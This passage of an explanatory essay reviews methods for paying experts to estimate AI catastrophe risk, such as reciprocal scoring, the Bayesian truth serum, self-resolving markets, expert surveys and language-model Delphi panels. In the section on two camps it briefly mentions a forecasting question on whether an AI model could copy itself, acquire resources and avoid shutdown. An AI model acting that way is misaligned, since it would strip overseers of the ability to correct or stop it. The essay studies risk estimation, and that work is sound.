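The second study was closer to real use. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with strong records spent two weeks estimating US deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. They also estimated how the totals would change under 11 policies and two combinations of policies, though nobody could ever check these effects directly. Each forecaster's bonus depended on the squared distance between their estimates and the other team's median. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. They expected the most from a combination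 of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order. The median forecast was that this combination would save over 40,000 lives.

The forecast totals could be checked, and they were too low. The forecasters' median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the actual number was just under 379,000. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, but the count had reached almost 317,000 by late September. So agreement between the teams did not guarantee accuracy. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of the 19 who replied said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by 15% on average.

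The method handles private information particularly badly, because a forecaster who has read an important article that nobody on the other team has seen scores better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams make this rare. If each of the other team's 50 members independently has a 10% chance of finding the article and shares it with teammates, the team will miss it only 0.5% of the time. But a large team may not help with confidential test results at an AI company, since everyone outside the company may lack them.

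*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes pairing each long-range question with a reciprocal one. Forecasters would estimate the probability of, for example, an engineered pandemic within 25 years, and also predict the other team's estimate. The sponsor could score that prediction the next day. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring on such questions.

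### Bayesian truth serum

Rewarding agreement discourages unpopular opinions. In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed a way round this called the Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent picks an answer and also predicts what share of the others will pick each answer. The respondent then earns

ln(actual share who gave the same answer / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean, plus a separate reward for predicting the shares accurately. An answer pays well if it is more common than people predicted, even if only a minority chose it.

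An example shows why this can reward honesty. Suppose many experts each run a private test on an AI system. If the system is dangerous, 30% of the tests will raise an alarm, and if it is safe, 10% will. Before testing, everyone thinks the system is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. An expert who saw an alarm thinks the system is probably dangerous and expects 25% of experts to have seen one. An expert who saw no alarm expects about 19%. These lower predictions pull the average below 25%, so the expert who saw an alarm expects "alarm" to be a surprisingly common answer.

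With a scale of $1,000, an expert who saw an alarm expects to gain $123 by reporting it and to lose $66 by denying it. An expert who saw no alarm expects to gain $7 by reporting that and to lose $202 by claiming to have seen one. These figures assume that everyone else reports honestly and that experts agree on the 30% and the 10%, or at least reason as if they did.

### Pricing AI developers' fees

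*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) proposes using the serum to set fees for AI developers. Some AI disasters would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for, so the threat of a lawsuit gives developers little reason to be careful. Under the proposal, the government would cover such losses, and developers would pay a fee for every training run above a certain size. A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the probabilities in a survey.

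The US government has run a similar scheme for nuclear power, but it set each plant's fee by multiplying the plant's maximum output by a fixed number, which gave operators no reward for operating more safely. A risk-based fee would reward them. If a disaster would cause $10 billion in damage, safety work that lowered its estimated probability from 1% to 0.1% would cut the fee from $100 million to $10 million. Developers could also tell the government how their private information affects the risk without revealing the information itself.

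Developers would have a reason to report low numbers. If the fee depended on the average of 100 answers, a developer who reported zero instead of 1% would save $1 million. Trout suggests either making the serum's rewards very large or leaving out a developer's own answer when calculating its fee. The second option seems much cheaper, but it gives developers a reason to exaggerate the risks of their competitors' models. Most respondents would have to be independent experts, so that each could expect the majority to be honest.

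The proposal includes heavy fines for collusion and modest rewards for whistleblowers. It would also ban private surveys of experts just before the official one, since the serum depends on respondents predicting others' answers from their own information. Trout says the available studies of the serum agree with the theory but that it needs more testing. Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which the serum improved honesty in online surveys. The respondents in that study had much less at stake than a developer facing a $100 million fee.

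### A market that resolves itself

The sponsor of a survey has to combine the experts' separate answers. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) adapts the market scoring rule so that experts take turns revising a single estimate and the final report takes the place of the outcome.

1. Experts arrive one at a time, see all earlier reports and replace the current estimate once each.
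2. After every report, the market closes with a fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
3. The last k experts, including the final one, receive a flat fee.
4. Everyone else earns a score for how much closer they brought the estimate to the final report.

The score uses cross-entropy, which averages the logarithmic payments for "yes" and "no", weighted by the final report f:

b[f × ln(new/old) + (1 − f) × ln((1 − new)/(1 − old))].

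Here "new" and "old" are the probabilities of yes after and before the revision. With b = $100, an expert who raises the estimate from 1% to 2% earns $1.80 if the final report is 4%, earns 39 cents if it is 2%, and loses 31 cents if it is 1%. The sponsor can run the same mechanism as an LMSR in which each "yes" share pays the final probability in dollars instead of $1 or nothing. In a market that opens at 1%, the sponsor pays at most the usual $460.52 for the scores, plus the flat fees.

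Experts near the end get a flat fee because they could easily mislead the expert who makes the final report. The tests in the section on bluffing raise an alarm 50% of the time if a catastrophe is coming and 5% of the time if it isn't. An expert whose test raised no alarm should lower the estimate from 1% to 0.5%, and expects to earn 14 cents by doing so. The expert could instead pretend to have seen an alarm and raise the estimate to 9.2%. Later experts would believe this and start from the wrong number.

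The lie earns an average of $8.46 if only one more expert reports before the close, and $3.05 if three more do. If five more report, their evidence outweighs the false alarm and the liar loses an average of 53 cents, so a k of 5 is enough to make honesty the better strategy in this example. The general formula in Srinivasan and colleagues gives a more conservative k of 36. At a flat fee of $50 each, 36 experts would cost $1,800, almost four times the cap on the scores.

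Their theorem shows that honest reporting is an equilibrium if k is large enough, and that anyone who deviates alone expects to earn less. It rests on five assumptions:

- experts are rational and risk-neutral, and know this of each other;
- they share the same starting beliefs about the outcome and about what evidence others might have;
- different evidence leads to different probabilities, so that others can work out an expert's evidence from the report;
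- each expert's evidence is independent of the others' once the outcome is given;
- every expert has some useful evidence, but nobody's is close to conclusive.

Independence fails if the experts have all read the same safety evaluation, or if each knows about one of two safeguards that would both have to fail. The last assumption excludes experts who have nothing to add and insiders who know the answer. Srinivasan and colleagues also note that the number of experts needed can change sharply when the estimate is very close to 0 or 1, but they see little need for forecasts there. But for AI risk, the sponsor often wants to know whether the probability is 0.1% or 1%.

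### When everyone repeats the same number

In most forms of peer-based payment, experts can do well by ignoring the question and agreeing on something obvious. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that these uninformative equilibria can pay at least as well as honesty. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three forecasters share a prize only if they give the same number for deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If two of them settle on any of these numbers, the third gains nothing by giving a different one.

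They reply that one diligent forecaster can be enough. If the others know that somebody in the group will always do the serious modelling, and expect that they would reach the same answer by doing it too, they can win only by doing the modelling themselves. Sponsors can encourage this by choosing forecasters who care about their reputations and requiring them to explain their forecasts.

In the self-resolving market, an expert who repeats the current estimate earns nothing, but the first expert to change it can profit if the others repeat the new one. For example, if the opening estimate is 1% and every expert then says 50%, the first collects $161.45. The others may still choose to repeat the estimate and earn nothing, since running a test could easily cost more than they would earn by honestly reporting its result.

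Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, argue that traders will answer the question even when the market itself determines their payments, because they need something to coordinate on and the question is the only thing they can all be sure the others have noticed. In their laboratory experiment, people traded in much the same way whether a real event or the market determined the payments. This shows that honest coordination can happen, but traders in a market on AI risk might have stronger reasons to coordinate on something else. Srinivasan and colleagues have not tested their own design. They describe the results of earlier tests of peer-based payment as mixed and dependent on details such as whether an uninformative equilibrium was available.

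### Control of the final report

Someone who wants a low estimate may try to make the final report, since the payments depend on it and no later fact can contradict it. Random closing makes this harder. If 5 of 50 participants want to push the estimate down, there is a 10% chance that one of them reports last. But the other 45 may mistake the manipulators' earlier reports for evidence.

The sponsor can average the last several reports in the market, or reserve the last k places for experts it trusts. Trusted experts would make the mechanism much more secure, but they would need evidence of their own. Without it, they would just repeat the previous report.

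Paying each expert based on the report a fixed number of places later would be quicker than waiting for the market to close, but it can expose the sponsor to unlimited losses. If that number is even, experts can alternate between reporting 0% and 100%. Each then appears to correct the previous report completely and to agree perfectly with the one that determines their payment. Basing everyone's payment on the same final report prevents this.

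### Different starting beliefs and shared errors

For AI extinction, the least realistic assumption is probably that all the experts start with the same beliefs, which Ostrovsky's theorem on ordinary markets also requires. Suppose an expert believes the risk is 20% but expects the final report to be 2%, because most of the others start from a much lower number and won't be persuaded. In a self-resolving market that opens at 1%, reporting 2% earns the expert 39 cents on average, while reporting 20% loses $14.89. If the expert therefore reports 2%, the sponsor learns what final report the expert expects but doesn't learn that the expert believes the risk is 20%.

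Researchers have designed variants that relax the assumption, but these usually need other assumptions. *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (2025) describes most mechanisms for unverifiable information as "surprisingly brittle". It also raises the possibility that the party a question is about manipulates what the experts see, which earlier work on peer-based payment had not covered. An AI company could do this by giving outside evaluators carefully chosen test results. The evaluators might then all be wrong even though they report honestly and agree with each other.

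No peer-based payment can correct an error that everyone shares. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes that traders submit evidence along with their beliefs, which would at least let the sponsor see whether they all rely on the same source. But the paper finds standard peer-based payment unsuitable for checking whether the evidence is sound.

Karger and colleagues try to limit shared bias by choosing forecasters with good records, who have mostly been right before and can expect each other to be mostly right again. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock would treat agreement between forecasters as an imperfect substitute for accuracy, and trust it only if it reduces noise or bias or helps to predict things that can be checked. A sponsor could therefore mix extinction questions with questions about AI that resolve within a year, and give more weight to experts who do well on those. But nobody has a record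 on extinction, and an expert who is good at predicting next year's benchmark scores may be no better than anyone else at judging whether AI will kill everyone by 2100.

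## What has been collected about AI risk

Since 2022, researchers have asked hundreds of experts for probabilities of AI disasters, and forecasting sites have gathered many more. Almost none of these probabilities came from a market scoring rule. Some researchers paid people to take part, sometimes adding prizes for accuracy, while the sites mostly offered points or play money. Nobody appears to have run a real-money market with bounded loss on AI catastrophe.

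### A monthly panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the US public about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys, which 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answered. The experts included computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers.

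*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts that a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public made between May 19 and June 10, 2026. One question asked whether AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median chance of 25% that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two medians gives about a 16% chance of an event by 2031, although that may not match any individual expert's view.

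The panel also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The experts' median answers depended on whether AI progress by 2030 is slow, so that AI remains a capable assistant, or rapid, so that it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
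| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Faster progress doesn't necessarily cause the gap between the columns. As with the AI rule that legislators adopt mostly when danger is high, rapid progress may tend to come with other things that raise the risk, such as an arms race. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore says the comparison only partly identifies the added risk.

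LEAP pays experts $166.67 per survey, superforecasters $83.33 and members of the public $8. It also offers prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations. It measures the accuracy of probabilities with the Brier score, which gives experts almost no reason to distinguish 0.08% from 1%. Murphy and colleagues warn that large prizes for the top performers can encourage extreme forecasts.

Some panellists skip questions because they have inside information. This avoids conflicts with their employers, but it excludes the people who may know most about those questions. Where no data will exist to settle a question, LEAP plans to ask its panellists for their best estimate of the true answer on the resolution date. It would probably use a peer-based payment to encourage honest answers.

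The LEAP panel's views also change quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, in a survey in April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact than they had nine months earlier. LEAP plans to repeat its recurring questions only once a year, whereas a market would let experts revise their estimates at any time.

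### A Delphi study of 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report much higher probabilities in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025, they ran a three-round Delphi study of 24 types of AI risk with 272 experts, who came from 37 countries according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). For each risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of a global collapse of democracy.

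The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if organisations carry on as they are. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Competition between developers came next among the most severe risks, at 16.6%. The experts still put every risk above 5% when they assumed practical safeguards.

A reader can't add these figures up because the categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 89% or more if the 24 risks were independent, but could be as low as 21.5% if they all described the same few disasters. A regulator would need to know which case is closer to the truth, and a market on combinations of answers could have shown this.

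The harm scale may also have raised the estimates. An expert with no idea how bad a risk is might spread the probability evenly over the five levels, which would put 20% on catastrophe. The scale also has no level for a $50 billion loss, because "severe" covers losses from $100 million to $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion.

The experts volunteered their time, and many became co-authors, which rewards taking part but not accuracy. They answered anonymously, so they had little to gain in reputation from giving any particular number. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as a summary of the panel's beliefs, not as calibrated frequencies.

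### Forecasting sites

Metaculus and Manifold host questions about smaller disasters, but few people take part. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* had 135 forecasters in January 2025. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* had 71 traders and a volume of 5,068 units of play money in October 2025. Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* had six traders and a volume of 904 units in February 2026, so its price mostly reflects the opinions of a few people.

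A stricter question about malfunctions appeared in October 2025 alongside Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023). The table compares all four questions with LEAP's.

| Forecast | Event | Deadline | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus, January 2025 | AI malfunction: 100 deaths or $1 billion | End of 2031 | 75% |
| Manifold, October 2025 | AI incident: 100 deaths or $1 billion | End of 2030 | 71% |
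| Metaculus, October 2025 | AI malfunction: 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | End of 2031 | 40% |
| Manifold, February 2026 | AI blamed for 1,000 deaths | End of 2035 | 73% |
| LEAP experts, mid-2026 | AI-driven event: 50 deaths or $100 billion | 2031 | About 16% |

All of these forecasts predate the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, and the prices may have moved a long way since.

The forecast on the stricter Metaculus question is about two and a half times as large as LEAP's, although it should be smaller. An event with 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage would also pass LEAP's lower thresholds, and Metaculus's term "malfunction" is narrower than LEAP's "AI-driven". The two groups may hold different beliefs, or they may expect judges to blame AI in different circumstances.

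Most of these numbers are far above the 1% in the running example, and a higher probability makes a bounded-loss market much cheaper. If the market opened at 16%, b would have to be about $640,000 to make it worth $50,000 to discover that the risk is really twice as high. The reserve would then be about $1.2 million, which a large foundation could afford, compared with nearly $59 million at 1%.

Manifold comes closest to a prediction market on AI risk with bounded loss, but it uses play money. Kalshi and Polymarket use order books, so a contract on AI harm there would not test a bounded-loss market either.

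Manifold's prices are even less informative about extinction. *The curve of AI death*, a post by a trader, says that markets on whether AI will wipe out humanity trade like opinion polls, since a correct "yes" can never pay. The post offers markets on a range of smaller death tolls instead. But the trader hadn't decided whether a pandemic would count if a laboratory had used AI to design the virus, and called it "shameful" for a market maker to leave such a big ambiguity.

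In another market, Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, traders bet on whether the median AI researcher in the next large survey will put the chance of such outcomes above 5%. In May 2026 the price was 69%, with 49 traders and a volume of 3,300 units. The market depends on the survey result, so it can pay out before any disaster, but a trader who knows how researchers usually answer needs no view on extinction.

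### The 2022 tournament

The best-known estimates of extinction risk come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts took part between June and October 2022. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, where they could earn money by persuading others. Reciprocal scoring determined rewards on long-range questions. The table shows the median probabilities for 2100.

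| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, despite the money offered for persuasion. Those who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of disaster from every source. They may have been better judges of risk, but people with unusual fears may also find it harder to predict the forecasts of people who don't share them.

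Differences in who took part could also explain much of the gap between the groups. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement work on AI risk. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject.

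By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that result and three benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Under an LMSR with b = $100, an expert who had moved the market's probability of the Olympiad result from 2.3% to 8.6% would have earned $132.

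Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a simple program that assumed nothing would change, or another that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change program, but not that it beat the trend program.

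Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so such results don't help a sponsor decide whose extinction estimates to trust. The sponsor could still weight experts by their records, as suggested earlier for peer-based payment, but on this evidence the weights would hardly change the combined estimate.

### Two camps on AI risk

A later project brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the results in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The worried group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. After each person had spent 50 to 100 hours on the project, the two groups had barely moved towards each other.

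The worried group and the sceptics both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The worried group put the chance of extinction or a comparably severe outcome from AI within the next 1,000 years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%, so much of their dispute is about when a disaster would come.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a search for questions resolving by 2030 that would narrow the disagreement between the groups. It reports that the typical pair started 22.7 percentage points apart, and that one of the best questions was expected to close only 1.2 points of that gap.

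One such question was whether independent testers would find that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, and said such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Multiplying the 1% chance of the finding by the 1% chance of catastrophe after it gives 0.01%, which is a tenth of the total risk they see. A market on the finding would therefore not cover the other nine tenths of that risk.

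These participants shared their evidence at length and still disagreed, so they don't fit Ostrovsky's assumption that traders start with the same beliefs. If they traded in one market, the price would probably depend mostly on which camp had more money.

### Smaller quantities

Losses from cybercrime are easier to check. The FBI publishes the losses reported to it each year, which reached nearly $21 billion in 2025. In the 2026 survey, LEAP's median expert forecast $46 billion for 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. In the rapid case, experts saw a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion. A sponsor could pay for these forecasts without asking a judge to decide which losses AI caused, although only the forecast for the scenario that occurs could be scored. But the total also includes crime that has nothing to do with AI.

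In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) try to isolate AI's contribution to harm by estimating the number of attackers, the attacks each attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per success, first without AI and then with it. Suppose that without AI, 100 groups each attempt 20 attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success does $1 million in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI raises the success rate to 10%, it adds another $100 million a year.

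Experts give a most likely value and a range for each part, and a computer simulates many combinations of these values to show how uncertain the total is. Murray and colleagues link the estimates to AI test scores, so a developer can update the risk estimate when a new model does better. They acknowledge that the results are hard to validate because there is little data on harm AI has caused. They also don't claim that the method works for diffuse harms such as disruption to the labour market.

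### Language models as experts

A model of this kind can need hundreds of estimates, and human experts are slow and expensive. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replace the experts with language models in *Scalable Delphi*. They give one language model several roles, such as different kinds of security specialist, and run a Delphi process among them. Another copy of the language model summarises the arguments.

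Lorenz and Fritz tested the estimates against known answers using three benchmarks that measure how often AI agents succeed at hacking tasks. They hid one agent's result and asked a panel of five roles to estimate it from the others in a single round. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the true results at 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20 when the average of the other results was used as the estimate.

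The models relied heavily on the identities of the agents they were evaluating. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation within each type of task fell to 0.30 on one benchmark and below zero on the other two. The models were also overconfident in some tests. The ranges they gave as plausible contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases.

An average error of about five percentage points is good when estimating a success rate of 40%, but useless for telling a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. Newer models may be better at estimating small risks, but the benchmarks would not show it because they measure common events.

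Lorenz and Fritz also used simulated panels to repeat three studies of human experts, two on AI-assisted cyberattacks and one on rising sea levels. The simulated panels agreed with the human ones on most quantities. They differed most on long-range forecasts and open-ended counts, where the human experts were also least certain. Agreement with human experts is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with a known answer, because both kinds of panel may have learned from the same mistaken sources.

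Sponsors may find simulated experts most useful for testing questions before paying people to answer them. In a study of ransomware, the simulated and human panels consistently disagreed, and the models' written reasoning showed that the question didn't make clear what to take as given. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded it and ran the panel again, the estimates became consistent. If the question were similarly ambiguous in the earlier example of a chain of AI failures, one expert might give the 10% chance of damage once safeguards have failed, while another might give the 1% chance overall.

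### How the format changes the answer

The largest known effect of answer format comes from a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament. Respondents gave a median extinction risk of 5% when asked for a percentage, and 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower, when asked for odds such as 1 in 1,000. The two versions also showed different examples of probabilities, which may have caused some of the difference.

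Nobody has published the same test on experts or superforecasters. An institute employee, commenting on the tournament's announcement, expected a smaller effect among them, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But even an effect a thousandth as large as the one on the public would change an estimate 750-fold. In the 2024 interview, Karger said researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

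The lowest probability a form accepts also affects the forecasts it collects. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI catastrophe by 2030 a 0.01% chance, and LEAP's experts later gave 0.08% for the slow scenario. Metaculus accepts nothing below 0.1%, so both groups would have had to report 0.1% there.

A different wording problem arose in LEAP, which asked what percentage of its panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The average expert answered 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate would also answer 23% if they expected that share of colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the error, as recorded in the discussion below its *Introducing LEAP*. Peer-based payment makes this mistake easy to make because experts paid this way are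 always, in effect, predicting what others will say.

Whether a forecast proves right can also depend on how the question defines its terms. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute ruled that this didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, so an expert who predicted the order exactly could still have lost money on the question.

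### Did the payments make a difference?

None of these projects can show whether payment improves estimates of AI risk, because the groups that were paid different amounts were also made up of different kinds of people. In LEAP, the experts earned twice as much per survey as the superforecasters and about 20 times as much as the public. The experts put the probability of a major AI harm event at 62%, the superforecasters at 70% and the public at 35%. Despite their lower pay, the superforecasters spent about twice as long as the experts on each of the early surveys, with a median of 90 minutes compared with 44. Habit and interest seem more likely than money to explain the extra time.

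Comparing the projects with each other also doesn't isolate the effect of payment. The tournament rewarded its AI experts by reciprocal scoring, and they put AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. LEAP's experts, who received a flat fee and accuracy prizes, gave between 2% and 10% depending on how fast AI improves. LEAP's payments may not explain its lower numbers, because it asked different people four years later. It also reduced the influence of panellists with ties to effective altruism, who made up 28% of its experts but only 14% of those it had invited. Murphy and colleagues found that this reweighting hardly changed their results, so those ties may not explain the difference either.

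How much superforecasters and AI experts disagree seems to depend more on the severity of the event than on the method. In 2022, superforecasters' probability of extinction from AI was about an eighth of the experts'. In 2026, their probability of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage was slightly higher than the experts'. Superforecasters appear to doubt that AI will kill nearly everyone, but not that it will do serious harm.

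To isolate the effect of payment, researchers would have to randomly assign it among similar people answering the same question. The 2021 test of reciprocal scoring did this, but its questions were about things such as temperatures and share prices a few weeks ahead. No published study seems to have done it for AI risk. According to Murphy and colleagues, the institute is running experiments on which form of peer-based payment best encourages accuracy while remaining clear to forecasters. If it ran these experiments within LEAP, it could also randomly ask some panellists for percentages and others for odds, and learn whether experts' answers also differ between the two formats, as the public's did by a factor of 750,000.
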